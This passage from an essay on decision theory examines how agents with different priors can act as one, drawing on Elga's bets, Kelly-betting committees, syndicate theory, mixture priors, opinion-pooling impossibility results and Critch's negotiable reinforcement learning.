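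Her choices may also vary from one moment to the next. Mahtani imagines a bookie who offers tickets at 50 and 51 cents. The person buys both, but the betting slips blow away, and five minutes later the bookie has to make the offers again. This time she might refuse both, although she has learned nothing about rain. If choices like these are typical of imprecise credences, she cannot work out in advance what she will do about Bet B, as backward induction requires.

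She could escape this difficulty by following maximin strictly, since her choices would then be predictable. Mahtani replies that this misdescribes the people imprecise credences were supposed to describe. She asks for a rule that allows such wavering but still makes it irrational to refuse both bets. She thinks the proposals about plans and sequences have the best chance of providing one. Their defenders can say that a person may waver over separate bets but has to act consistently when she sees several choices as parts of one plan. They would still have to answer Sally's case.

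Elga's own view also faces a problem. If rational people have sharp credences and bet accordingly, everyone who wavers over a range of prices is irrational. Elga could reply that these people only fall short of an ideal, but Mahtani points out that refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense. Ordinary people waver all the time yet would not refuse both bets, and an ideal that almost nobody meets does not explain why.

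Mahtani's objection has less force against Sud's rule, which requires only that a person might refuse Bet B, not that she can predict whether she will, and wavering makes her more likely to refuse. The objection does not affect Ann and Bob. Their credences are sharp, so each can predict the other exactly, and Bob vetoes Bet A because he correctly predicts Ann's choice.

### Does looking ahead concede the point?

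This dispute resumed in July 2026, when Vasco Grilo summarized Elga's article in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo agreed with Elga's conclusion and used it to reject an argument that relies on imprecise probabilities to show that we may have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another.

Michael St Jules replied that an imprecise believer should take Bet A to avoid refusing both bets. If she refuses Bet A and can't guarantee she will take Bet B, she may finish with nothing when she could have had $5. In the remaining cases she cannot rank taking Bet A against refusing it, so St Jules thinks she can ignore them. This is close to Sud's reasoning.

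The argument relies heavily on ignoring the cases she cannot rank. Suppose she will decide on Bet B by tossing a coin, whatever she does about Bet A. Then Bet B has the same expected value in either case, and taking Bet A adds only the expected value of Bet A itself. This is −$5 on the probability function that gives H a probability of 0.8, so by that function she pays $5 in expectation to rule out refusing both bets. She has to take Bet A only if avoiding a foreseeable waste of money matters more than this expected loss.

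Grilo responded that imprecise probabilities were supposed to leave a person free to take or refuse Bet A. If she has to take it, she may seem to have conceded Elga's point. St Jules answered that she needs this freedom only when Bet A is offered alone. St Jules is right, because Elga himself asked for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves a single bet optional. A rule that does this meets his challenge, even if it later fails with the doors in Sud's game show.

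Another participant, Evan LaForge, denied that there were really two choices. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can choose among four options: Bet A, Bet B, both or neither. Taking both is better than taking neither whatever happens, so she rules out taking neither and picks from the other three. Grilo posted a reply written by the AI model Claude, which argued that knowing about two choices does not turn them into one, because she still has to decide on Bet B after she has settled Bet A. LaForge held that a rational person would not abandon her earlier choice without new information. That is a principle about keeping to plans, so it has to be tested against Sally's case.

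A commenter called simon, who had also worked through the problem with Claude, connected it with a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond considers a person's behavior in every possible sequence of choices. Roughly, he assumes three things:

- Only the outcomes that her possible plans lead to matter, not the way the choices are arranged.
- She carries out the plans she makes.
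- She treats each later choice as she would if it were the whole problem.

Anyone who meets all three conditions acts as though she were maximizing expected value with a single probability function. LaForge's argument uses the first two, so a defender of imprecise credences who accepts that argument has to reject the third condition. Sally's case is an argument for the third.

A committee can reject the third condition more easily than Sally can. Sally has only her own earlier choice to look back on, and she cares only about money. Ann may have made a promise to Bob, who can respond if she breaks it.

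### Holding Ann to her promise

St Jules mentions Parfit's hitchhiker, a well-known problem that closely matches Ann's position. A traveler is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at judging honesty will take her to town only if she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, paying no longer benefits her, so if she is the kind of person who would then refuse, the driver leaves her behind. Similarly, Bob will approve Bet A only if he expects Ann to approve Bet B afterward, which she would rather not do. In each case, both people do better if the one who acts second can make a promise that she will keep.

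Chandler says that rationality doesn't require the ability to bind oneself in advance, because being rational doesn't determine which options a person has. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Ann and Bob are irrational, but it doesn't get them their $5, so they should look for ways to bind themselves in advance.

The simplest solution is to ask the outsider to offer the bets as a package, but he may refuse. Ann could instead give up her veto over Bet B on condition that Bob approves Bet A. Bob would then approve Bet A and take Bet B as well, because he prefers a guaranteed $5 to Bet A alone. If Ann gave up her veto unconditionally, Bob would refuse Bet A and take only Bet B, which she thinks is worth −$7.50. She must also be unable to take her veto back once the committee holds Bet A.

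Ann and Bob could instead leave $8 from the shared purse with a third person, who keeps it if the committee takes Bet A and then refuses Bet B. After Bet A, Ann would get $5 by approving Bet B and an expected $4.50 by vetoing it, so she approves. Bob can foresee this, so he approves Bet A. They get the deposit back and make their $5. Both prefer this arrangement to doing nothing, so the committee could adopt it under its own unanimity rule.

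If Ann and Bob expect many more pairs of bets like this one, on new events about which they disagree just as much, they may not need a deposit. Suppose Bob will never again approve a first bet if Ann breaks her promise. By her own estimate, breaking it gains her $7.50 once, but she misses out on $5 from each later pair. If the chance of another pair is above 60% after each one, she expects more than one and a half later pairs, so keeping her promise is worth more. This requires Bob to remember what she did.

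Ann cannot simply promise to pay Bob a fine, because they share their money and the fine would cost her nothing. She also cannot pay him in advance to put up with the risk of Bet A.

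## Bets between subagents with separate purses

While Ann and Bob share a purse, a bet between them leaves the amount in it unchanged. Suppose they split the purse, so that each has $100 and cares only about their own money. They can now bet with each other about H. Once they have made every bet they both want, they agree on what a small ticket on H is worth, although Ann still gives H a 10% chance and Bob still gives it 80%.

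### What the members can stake

A bet between members is meaningful only if each owns something that both value and the loser actually hands it over. Members could bet money from separate accounts. Influence over later decisions might also work. A manager who is wrong about one product could have less say over the next. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, a post that followed a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, explores this idea using a theorem by Andrew Critch. Betting influence requires members who care about the later decisions and cannot take back what they lose.

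The members also need a reason to stop betting. If every dollar is worth the same to them, two members with different credences will keep raising the stakes until one runs out of money. Most people become more cautious as they stand to lose more, and logarithmic utility is a simple way to describe this. With logarithmic utility, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, so a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with $50 as to someone with $100. A member with this utility endorses a bet if it raises the expected logarithm of her wealth.

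Gamblers call the resulting way of choosing stakes Kelly betting. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) note in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that, over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than an otherwise identical person who chooses stakes differently.

### Trading until the prices meet

A member's betting price is the price at which she will neither buy nor sell one more small ticket that pays $1 if H happens. Before any trade, it equals her credence in H, so Ann's is 10 cents and Bob's is 80.

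Suppose Ann sells Bob tickets on H at 45 cents each. Each ticket makes Bob richer if H happens and poorer if it does not. Another ticket would pay him when he already has plenty and cost him money when he has little, so his betting price falls. Ann's betting price rises because each sale makes her poorer if H happens and richer if it does not.

| Tickets sold | Ann's wealth if H / if not | Bob's wealth if H / if not | Ann's betting price | Bob's betting price |
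|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 / $100.00 | $100.00 / $100.00 | 10 cents | 80 cents |
| 50 | $72.50 / $122.50 | $127.50 / $77.50 | 16 cents | 71 cents |
| 100 | $45.00 / $145.00 | $155.00 / $55.00 | 26 cents | 59 cents |
| 141.4 | $22.22 / $163.64 | $177.78 / $36.36 | 45 cents | 45 cents |

To find Ann's final betting price, we divide her probability for each outcome by her wealth in that outcome. An extra dollar is worth 0.1/22.22 = 0.0045 to her if H happens and 0.9/163.64 = 0.0055 if it does not. A ticket that pays $1 only if H happens is therefore worth 0.0045/(0.0045 + 0.0055), or 45 cents, to her. Bob's figures, 0.8/177.78 and 0.2/36.36, come to the same values, so he has the same price and neither wants to trade further.

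Both are pleased with what they have done. Ann's probabilities make her position worth as much to her as $134 for certain, and Bob's make his worth as much to him as $129 for certain. They have only $200 between them, so at least one of them is too optimistic, but neither has been tricked.

The price of 45 cents follows from a general rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that a Kelly bettor with wealth w and credence p, who can buy or sell at a price m, will end up with wp/m if H happens. The members can win only from each other, so these amounts must add up to their original total:

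w_Ann × p_Ann/m + w_Bob × p_Bob/m = w_Ann + w_Bob.

Solving for m gives the average of their credences, weighted by wealth. With equal wealth, this is (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. If Ann had started with $300 and Bob with $100, the price would have been 27.5 cents.

The rule assumes that Ann and Bob make all their trades at one price and that neither tries to influence it. Two people are more likely to haggle. Nau points out that with logarithmic utility, the final price then depends on the order of the bets and on how the bettors share the gains. Their betting prices would meet at about 31 cents if Ann took all the gains, leaving Bob no better off than before by his own probabilities, and at about 60 cents if Bob took them all.

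### Small bets from an outsider

An outsider now offers Ann and Bob the two pairs from the table of four bets, with cents in place of dollars. They will split each bet equally. Because their betting price is now 45 cents, both value these small bets much as the single bettor with a credence of 0.45 did. Both endorse 1a and 1b, and both oppose 2a and 2b. Under either the unanimity rule or the any-member rule, they therefore accept pair 1 and make 5 cents for certain, and they refuse pair 2, which would have lost them 5 cents for certain.

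The agreement holds only for small bets, because a large one changes how much the members value money in each outcome. If the stakes were dollars again, Ann would refuse to take all of bet 1b herself but would accept half of it. The agreement also covers only H. If the outsider offers bets on another event that the members disagree about, they need to trade on that event too.

### How wealth records who was right

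Suppose H happens. Ann has $22.22 of the $200, which is 1/9, and Bob has the other 8/9. These fractions are also what a person would get by applying Bayes' rule to the question of which of them to believe. Someone who started out thinking that Ann's and Bob's probabilities were equally likely to be the right ones would calculate

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/9

for Ann, and 8/9 for Bob. If H does not happen, Ann ends up with 9/11 of the money, which again matches Bayes' rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that Kelly bettors always redistribute their wealth in this way.

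Suppose they then bet on a second event, which both think is independent of H. Ann again gives it a 10% chance and Bob gives it 80%. If H happened, Bob has most of the money, so the price of a ticket on the second event is 1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 80, or about 72 cents. If H did not happen, the price is about 23 cents. The pair acts as though it had learned something about the second event from H, although neither member has.

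This also explains why the averaged opinion of the two forecasters for Lima and Oslo treated rain in one city as evidence of rain in the other. If they are Kelly bettors, rain in Lima moves money to the forecaster who expected more rain in both cities, and that forecaster then has more effect on the price for Oslo. Together they bet like a single person with a mixture prior, a weighted average of their two priors, who would learn from each event which forecaster to trust.

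Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and random, fixed credences in an event with a true probability of one half. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed how often the event had happened so far. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, after which the richest bettors were those with credences near two thirds. Since no bettor changed her credence, the price adjusted only because money moved from worse forecasters to better ones.

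The committee also cannot do much worse than its best member, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. After any series of bets, a member's wealth equals her starting wealth times the probability she gave to the whole series of outcomes, divided by the probability the market prices gave to it. No member can hold more than the committee's total wealth, so if Ann and Bob start with equal wealth, the market prices must give the actual outcomes at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave them.

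Some people stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the Kelly amount is exactly equivalent to staking the full amount with a credence halfway between one's own and the market price. If Ann staked half and Bob staked the full amount, her $100 would count as only $50, and the price would rise from 45 to about 57 cents. In another simulation, where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept jumping around because recent outcomes affected it too much.

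### Combining several bettors into one

We can replace a group of Kelly bettors with a single Kelly bettor who has all their money and their average credence, and an outsider would see no difference in the bets.

Suppose an outsider will buy or sell any number of tickets on H at 50 cents. Bob and Ann start with $100 each. Bob stakes $60 on H and Ann stakes $80 against it, so together they have a net $20 against H. Carol, who has $200 and a credence of 0.45, makes the same net bet alone, staking 10% of her wealth, or $20, against H.

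If H happens, Ann has $20 left, Bob has $160, and Carol has $180, the same as their total. If Carol reached her credence by giving Ann's and Bob's opinions equal weight, she now gives Ann's a weight of 1/9 and Bob's 8/9, which match their shares of the remaining money. When the outsider offers the same terms on a new event, Ann stakes $16 against it and Bob stakes $96 on it, so together they stake a net $80 on it. Carol's credence is now about 0.72, and she also stakes $80 on it.

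The match would fail if all three cared only about expected money. Ann and Bob would each bet $100, on opposite sides, and their bets would cancel out. Carol would bet all $200 against H because her credence is slightly below the price. Treating Ann and Bob as one bettor rather than two would then make a difference of $200.

An agent made of Kelly bettors can contain other agents of the same kind, and nobody needs to know which bettors belong to which agent. For example, a department that bets as one person can join a firm that also bets as one person, with influence in proportion to its money. By contrast, when a voting bloc casts all its votes for the side that most of its members favor, a small change in membership can switch all of its votes.

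The match is exact only if the outsider buys and sells at the same price. If he sells tickets at 52 cents and buys them at 48, Ann and Bob together lose 4 cents whenever one of them buys a ticket from him and the other sells him one. They should trade with each other first and take only the remaining bet to him.

### What the agreed price reveals

It would be a mistake to infer from the small bets Ann and Bob accept and refuse after the trade that both have a credence of 0.45 in H. As Nau explains, a person's betting price depends on her probability for each outcome multiplied by the value of an extra dollar to her in that outcome. Finance theorists call the result a risk-neutral probability, because it is the credence we would infer if we wrongly assumed that she valued an extra dollar equally in every outcome.

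The price someone will pay for a bet can differ from her probability even if nobody has traded. Suppose a homeowner with logarithmic utility thinks there is a 1% chance of a flood that would destroy two thirds of her wealth. She will pay almost 3 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a flood, since a dollar would be worth three times as much to her then. An observer who didn't know about her house might think she overestimated the chance of a flood.

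Nau describes two methods for combining the opinions of experts who each have a range of probabilities. In one, which uses risk-neutral probabilities, the experts bet with each other. Experts whose ranges do not overlap trade until the ranges meet, and an observer who arrives afterward sees a single set of consistent prices. If the experts also learn from each other's offers, it may be impossible to predict where they will end up.

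To model the trading, Nau imagines an arbitrageur who deals with each expert at the worst price the expert will accept and keeps the difference. If Ann and Bob met this arbitrageur before trading with each other, he could take about $48 from them for certain, and their betting prices would meet at about 46 cents. If they trade with each other first, they keep this money and the arbitrageur finds nothing to exploit.

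In Nau's other method, the experts all bet against one opponent and never trade with each other. Each expert names several prices and the fraction of her total stake she would risk at each, with larger fractions at prices that favor her more. The opponent can add up all the offers without knowing whether they come from one expert or several. Each expert's opinion counts in proportion to her total stake.

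Disagreement still costs the experts money under this method, but the limits on their stakes cap the loss. In Nau's example, one expert will sell at 40 cents and another will buy at 50, and the opponent is certain to make 5% of their combined stakes. Suppose Ann and Bob would each risk their whole $100 at their own credences. The opponent could buy 111 tickets from Ann at 10 cents, the most she could pay out on, and sell the same number to Bob at 80 cents, making almost $78.

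Nau recommends this method for a small group judging a few events with unclear evidence, because it measures how much the experts disagree. Direct betting is better suited to large numbers of people and events, as in financial markets.

### Other attitudes to risk

Averaging credences gives the right price for Kelly bettors, but people with other attitudes to risk reach other prices. Someone with exponential utility is equally willing to accept a particular bet whatever her wealth. When people with this kind of utility trade, the odds implied by the price are a geometric average of their own odds. If Ann and Bob tolerate risk equally well, we multiply their odds and take the square root. Ann's odds on H are 1 to 9 and Bob's are 4 to 1, which gives √(1/9 × 4) = 2/3, or 2 to 3. The price is 40 cents instead of 45.

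A member who tolerates more risk has more influence, because she makes larger bets. In one of Nau's examples, two experts with exponential utility start with betting prices of 0.3 and 0.4, and the expert at 0.4 tolerates twice as much risk. Their prices meet at 0.3652, closer to 0.4.

The geometric average does not give more weight to a member whose predictions come true. If Ann and Bob have exponential utility and H happens, Bob gets richer but does not bet differently as a result. If they disagree in the same way about a second, independent event, its price is again 40 cents. The pair still acts as though it had a single prior, but the two events are independent under that prior, as both members believe.

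When there are more than two possible outcomes, the geometric average can also fall outside the range of the members' probabilities. Suppose Ann's probabilities for three states are 80%, 10% and 10%, and Bob's are 10%, 80% and 10%. Both give the third state 10%, but if they have exponential utility and equal risk tolerance, they end up valuing a ticket on it at 15 cents. Each has bet on a favorite state and expects to be rich, so an extra dollar is especially valuable in the third state, where neither has won. *Who should we believe?* (Gollier, 2003) gives other examples in which a group's probability lies outside the range of its members'.

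Gollier's general result is that a group's probabilities lean toward the opinions of its more risk-tolerant members, because they bear more of the group's risk. A member who bears no risk has no effect on the group's choices about risk. But most people's risk tolerance changes with their wealth, faster for some than for others, so the group's probabilities may depend on how much money it has.

Suppose Ann has logarithmic utility, while Bob's utility is the square root of his wealth, which makes him less cautious. They agree to divide their money to maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights chosen so that a ticket on H is worth about 45 cents to them when they have $200 in total. With the same weights, the ticket is worth about 24 cents if they have $20 and about 66 cents if they have $2,000, so no single prior describes their bets at all three levels of wealth. The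 ticket's value changes because Bob bears more of the risk as they get richer, which gives his opinion more weight.

The economist Robert Wilson defined a syndicate as a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), he studied when such a group has its own utility function and probabilities, so that it chooses like one consistent person.

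His main theorem is that members with different beliefs act like one person if and only if, in each state, each member gets a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of the total money. Ann and Bob meet this condition when both have logarithmic utility. Ann then gets 1/9 of the total if H happens and 9/11 if it does not. They do not meet the condition when Bob has square-root utility.

Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, found that half of this theorem is wrong, because linear shares are sufficient but not necessary for a group to act like one person. A version of their three-member counterexample adds Dan to Ann and Bob. Ann and Bob have logarithmic utility and equal weight, while Dan has square-root utility and a credence of 0.45. Ann and Bob together act like one person with the same credence as Dan, so the three of them also act on 0.45, although their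 shares are not linear.

This group can't form in just any order, because Bob and Dan could not act as one person by themselves. If they formed a partnership and invited Ann to join, they could not describe it to her with one set of probabilities and one utility function, even though the group would have both as soon as she joined.

The published version of *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) proves a corrected result, that a group can act like one person whatever its members believe only if they have linear shares. Gollier states a similar condition. A group weighs opinions the same way at every level of wealth only if each additional dollar changes every member's risk tolerance by the same constant amount. Groups in which everyone has logarithmic utility meet this condition, as do groups in which everyone has exponential utility, but a group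 with one member of each kind does not.

### When every dollar is worth the same

*Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) shows that members who care only about expected money stake all their wealth unless the price exactly equals their credence. The market price is then a quantile of the members' credences. If all members have the same wealth and the price is 40 cents, about 40% of them have credences above 0.4 and about 60% have credences below it.

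This price can favor the opposite side from the average. In an example from Airiau and colleagues, five bettors have credences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. If they care only about expected money, the price is 40 cents, which reflects the majority's opinion. If they are Kelly bettors, it is 52 cents, which matches their average credence, because the price then gives more weight to the high confidence of the bettor at 0.9.

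Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, concluded that with bettors of this kind, the price is only a rough guide to their average belief. At a price of 50 cents, half the money comes from people with credences above 0.5 and half from people with credences below 0.5, so the average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied to an earlier version of this argument by showing that, in many models with more cautious bettors, the price is usually close to the average belief.

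If Ann and Bob value every dollar the same, they trade at 50 cents. Bob spends his $100 on tickets for H and Ann spends hers on tickets against it. Bob will have $200 if H happens and nothing otherwise, and Ann will have the reverse. They stop only because neither has anything left to bet. Ann still thinks a ticket for H is worth 10 cents and Bob still thinks it is worth 80, so trading has not brought their betting prices closer.

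Ann and Bob are now safe from the outsider as long as nobody lends them money. If he offers the losing pair at its original size, Ann wants bet 2a but could not pay if H happened, and Bob wants bet 2b but could not pay if H did not happen. For the same reason, they again miss the certain $5 from the winning pair if he offers those bets one at a time. Ann wants bet 1a but cannot cover it, while Bob could cover it but thinks it is a bad bet. With bet 1b, their positions are reversed.

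## One plan for subagents with different priors

Suppose Ann and Bob pool their money again. Before any offers arrive, they agree on what the committee will do in every situation it might face. Computer scientists call such a plan a policy. "Take Bet A and then Bet B" is a policy, and so is "buy a ticket tomorrow if the morning is cloudy". A policy can also begin with a coin toss that decides which of two other policies to follow. Ann would want to veto Bet B once the committee held Bet A, so they also need a way to hold each other to the agreement. Assume for now that they have one.

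Ann and Bob will rank many policies differently, because they disagree about H. But they should at least reject a policy if they both expect another one to do better. A committee that meets this requirement bets as if it had a single prior.

### Why the best policies use a mixture prior

The main step of the proof comes from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). Each policy is a point on a graph, with Ann's expected gain on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If Ann and Bob toss a coin to choose between two policies, the result lies on the straight line between those policies' points. The points for all policies therefore fill a convex shape, one without dents or holes.

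Now take a policy that no other policy beats for both members. No point of the shape lies both above it and to the right of it, so we can draw a straight line through its point that separates the shape from the region above and to the right. This line cannot slope upward, because it would then cut into that region. So there is a weight w, from 0 to 1, for which the policy gives the highest possible value of

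w × (Ann's expected gain) + (1 − w) × (Bob's expected gain).

Because Ann and Bob share a purse, a policy brings both of them the same amount of money X(s) in each state s. They disagree only about how probable the states are. The weighted sum is therefore

w × Σ P_Ann(s) X(s) + (1 − w) × Σ P_Bob(s) X(s) = Σ (w P_Ann(s) + (1 − w) P_Bob(s)) X(s).

The part in parentheses on the right is a mixture prior, so the policy earns the most expected money under that prior. The converse also holds, because a policy that was better for both members would raise the weighted sum. With more than two members, the same proof works in more dimensions.

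Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a stricter standard, under which a policy fails if another is better for one member and no worse for the other. A policy that passes still maximizes expected value under some mixture, but a policy that maximizes expected value under a mixture is guaranteed to pass only if both weights are positive. If all the weight is on Ann and she values two policies equally, the committee might choose the one that is worse for Bob.

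The proof would fail without coin tosses. Suppose the committee must choose one of three prizes: $10 if H is true, $10 if H is false, or $4 for certain. Ann values them at $1, $9 and $4, and Bob at $8, $2 and $4. Ann prefers the $4 to the first prize and Bob prefers it to the second, so neither prize is better than the $4 for both of them. Yet the $4 is not best under any prior, because one of the other prizes is always worth at least $5. If the committee can toss a coin between the first two prizes, both members prefer that to the $4, since the toss is worth $5 to each. This example is adapted from Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*.

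### Which priors fit Elga's bets

Here is what the committee could do with Elga's two bets, and the credences in H for which each response is best.

| Policy | Ann expects | Bob expects | Best for credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | +$12.50 | −$5.00 | up to 0.4 |
| Both bets | +$5.00 | +$5.00 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Bet B only | −$7.50 | +$10.00 | from 0.6 up |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | none |

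If Ann's weight is w, the mixture's credence in H is 0.8 − 0.7w, so taking both bets is best when w is between 2/7 and 4/7.

A committee that acts on any mixture of Ann's and Bob's priors will therefore take at least one of the bets. Its credence in H could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Even if it takes both bets, we can conclude only that a credence between 0.4 and 0.6 would explain its choice.

The range narrows somewhat because Ann and Bob get nothing if they make no agreement. Bob will therefore not agree to take only Bet A, and Ann will not agree to take only Bet B. They might agree to toss a coin between taking both bets and taking only Bet A. This policy is worth $8.75 to Ann and nothing to Bob, but it is optimal only at a credence of exactly 0.4. So every optimal policy that leaves neither worse off than no agreement fits a credence from 0.4 to 0.6.

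Bargaining may not narrow the range of credences any further. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two members' gains. Here that means taking both bets, which determines what the committee should do but is consistent with every credence in the range.

More offers would narrow the range of possible credences. If the outsider also offers a single ticket for 50 cents, buying it rules out credences below 0.5, and refusing it rules out credences above 0.5. If he offers a ticket at every whole-cent price, an optimal policy is to buy below some cutoff and refuse above it, which fixes the credence to within a cent. But Ann and Bob still have to choose the cutoff, and any cutoff from 10 to 80 cents is optimal under some mixture.

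### How the weights change with evidence

When a committee with a mixture prior conditionalizes, influence moves to the member who predicted better, as money did between the Kelly bettors. After the members learn E, Ann's weight is proportional to w × P_Ann(E), and Bob's to (1 − w) × P_Bob(E). If the committee instead keeps averaging with the original weights, it will abandon its plan.

In Seidenfeld's example, two medical experts want the same thing for a patient. Treatment 1 works if the patient does not have a certain allergy, and Treatment 2 works if he does. The first expert thinks there is a 40% chance of the allergy and a 20% chance that it is sunny in China. The second puts these chances at 60% and 80%. Both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy. A third plan is to check the weather, which reduces the payoff by 0.01, then give Treatment 2 if it is sunny and Treatment 1 if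 it is not.

| Plan | First expert | Second expert | Average of the priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Check the weather first | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under the averaged prior, checking the weather is best. If it is sunny, the second expert's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of the allergy becomes 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, which favors Treatment 2. If the experts went back to equal weights, the probability would be 0.50 and they would have no reason to prefer either treatment, so they would have paid for the weather check without benefiting from it.

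Seidenfeld objects to the third plan because it spends money on information that both experts consider irrelevant, and because each thinks his own favorite treatment would do better. He proposes a permissive rule for teams, which here allows Treatment 1 or Treatment 2 but not the third plan, since neither expert thinks that plan is best. He describes a trial that used this approach with five experts to compare two drugs for controlling blood pressure during heart surgery. If all five favored the same drug for a patient, the patient received it. Otherwise, the researchers assigned whichever drug would make the trial more informative.

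This is a sensible use of disagreement when there will be more patients, but with only one patient, the experts still have to choose a treatment. If they toss a coin, each expects 0.50. Each expects 0.55 from checking the weather, because he thinks it will probably select his own favorite. In effect, they are betting control of the treatment on the weather.

Returning to the original weights can also lead to a sure loss. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) describes a company, Acme, whose board is evenly split. Half the members give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverse the figures. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent, and the board bets according to the average of its members' current credences.

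A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves give this a 5/9 chance, so the board accepts. A year later, the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average credence in that is 1/2, so it accepts again. It has paid $38,000 and will collect $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a bet on the balloon factory's success and made the same profit.

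A board with a mixture prior would refuse the second bet. The members who were pessimistic about anvils were also optimistic about balloons, and the anvil failure doubles their weight relative to the others. The chance of a balloon failure falls to 4/9, and at that probability the bet loses about $1,560 on average.

### Rules that use only present opinions

Acme might hope for a better formula that turns its members' present credences into credences for the group. Russell and colleagues prove that no formula can meet all of these conditions:

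- Pooling opinions and then learning something gives the same result as learning it and then pooling.
- It makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- The formula treats all states alike.
- If every member gives a claim the same credence, so does the group.

The proof uses an example with three states. One member gives them probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and the other gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The group must give the third state 2/7, because both members do, and it must treat the first two alike, so each gets 5/14. Then everyone learns that the first state is false. The group's credence in the second state should rise to 5/9. But one member now gives the two remaining states 2/3 and 1/3, and the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3, so a formula that treats all members alike and all states alike must give each state 1/2.

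The first, second and fourth conditions already conflict for a group of two. Russell and colleagues also show that, if learning and then pooling must give the same result as pooling and then learning, a group's credence in a claim cannot depend only on its members' credences in that claim, unless one member alone determines the group's credence.

A mixture prior with equal starting weights gives 5/9 in the three-state example. The first member thought the false state much less likely than the second did, so she now has twice the weight, even though their current opinions mirror each other. The theorem doesn't apply to this committee because its opinion depends on its members' past predictions as well as their current opinions. The committee still agrees with its members whenever they all agree about a claim.

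Russell and colleagues consider a similar solution, in which the group averages its members' priors once and then updates only on evidence. One drawback is that the group ignores any later changes of opinion that don't come from that evidence. This doesn't matter for Ann and Bob as long as they conditionalize on what they both learn, but it would matter if Bob noticed a mistake in his original reasoning.

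Another solution is for the group to take the geometric average of its members' probabilities for each state, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Bettors with exponential utility do this in effect when they trade. The group then gets the same result whether it pools before or after learning. Russell and colleagues prove that weighted versions of this rule are the only rules that have this property, treat all states alike, and never change the group's probabilities abruptly when opinions change slightly.

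The geometric rule protects Acme from the stockbroker, but it does so by making the board refuse her first bet, on which every member expects to make about $556. The board refuses because the rule gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. No mixture of the members' priors would lead the board to refuse, since every mixture puts that chance at 5/9.

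Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, shows how to measure such a departure. A bet that wins $1 if exactly one factory succeeds and loses $1 otherwise is worth 11 cents to every board member and nothing under the geometric rule. Nascimento proves that the largest such gap, over all bets with stakes of at most $1, equals the distance from the group's probabilities to the nearest mixture. This distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all the states, which here is 1/9. A group whose probabilities are close to a mixture will therefore overrule its members only when little is at stake.

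### When the members also want different things

The proof that the committee acts on a mixture prior assumed a shared purse. Without one, Ann and Bob may want different things, but the best policies still maximize a weighted sum of the utility each expects, where utility measures how much a member values an outcome. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when members share a prior, such a policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch shows that fixed weights are not enough when their priors differ.

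In his example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake will look either red or green to the robot. One owner, Red, is 90% sure it will look red, and the other, Green, is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. But if the robot gives Red the whole cake when it looks red and Green the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

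A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot do this. It always gives the cake to Green if Red's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives the cake to Red if the weight is above 2/3. Even if the robot breaks ties according to color, at least one owner expects no more than 20.

The general rule resembles conditionalizing on a mixture prior. At each step, the agent takes the action that maximizes

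w_1 × P_1(observations so far) × E_1[U_1] + w_2 × P_2(observations so far) × E_2[U_2].

P_1 is the first member's prior probability of the agent's observations, given the actions it took. E_1[U_1] is the utility that member now expects from the action and the rest of the policy, by her own updated beliefs and values. The second member's terms are defined the same way. Each member's weight therefore grows or shrinks according to how well she predicted the observations. If the cake looks red, equal weights become 0.9 for Red and 0.1 for Green, and Red gets the whole cake.

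To prove the rule, Critch imagines a weighted coin that nobody can see. If it lands heads, the world works as the first member believes and only her values count. If it lands tails, the same is true of the second. The agent's observations are evidence about the coin, and Bayes' rule gives the changing weights. The coin is a fiction, as Critch says, since accurate forecasts don't make someone's wishes more important. They give a member more influence only because each member was willing, in making the agreement, to give up influence in cases she thought unlikely.

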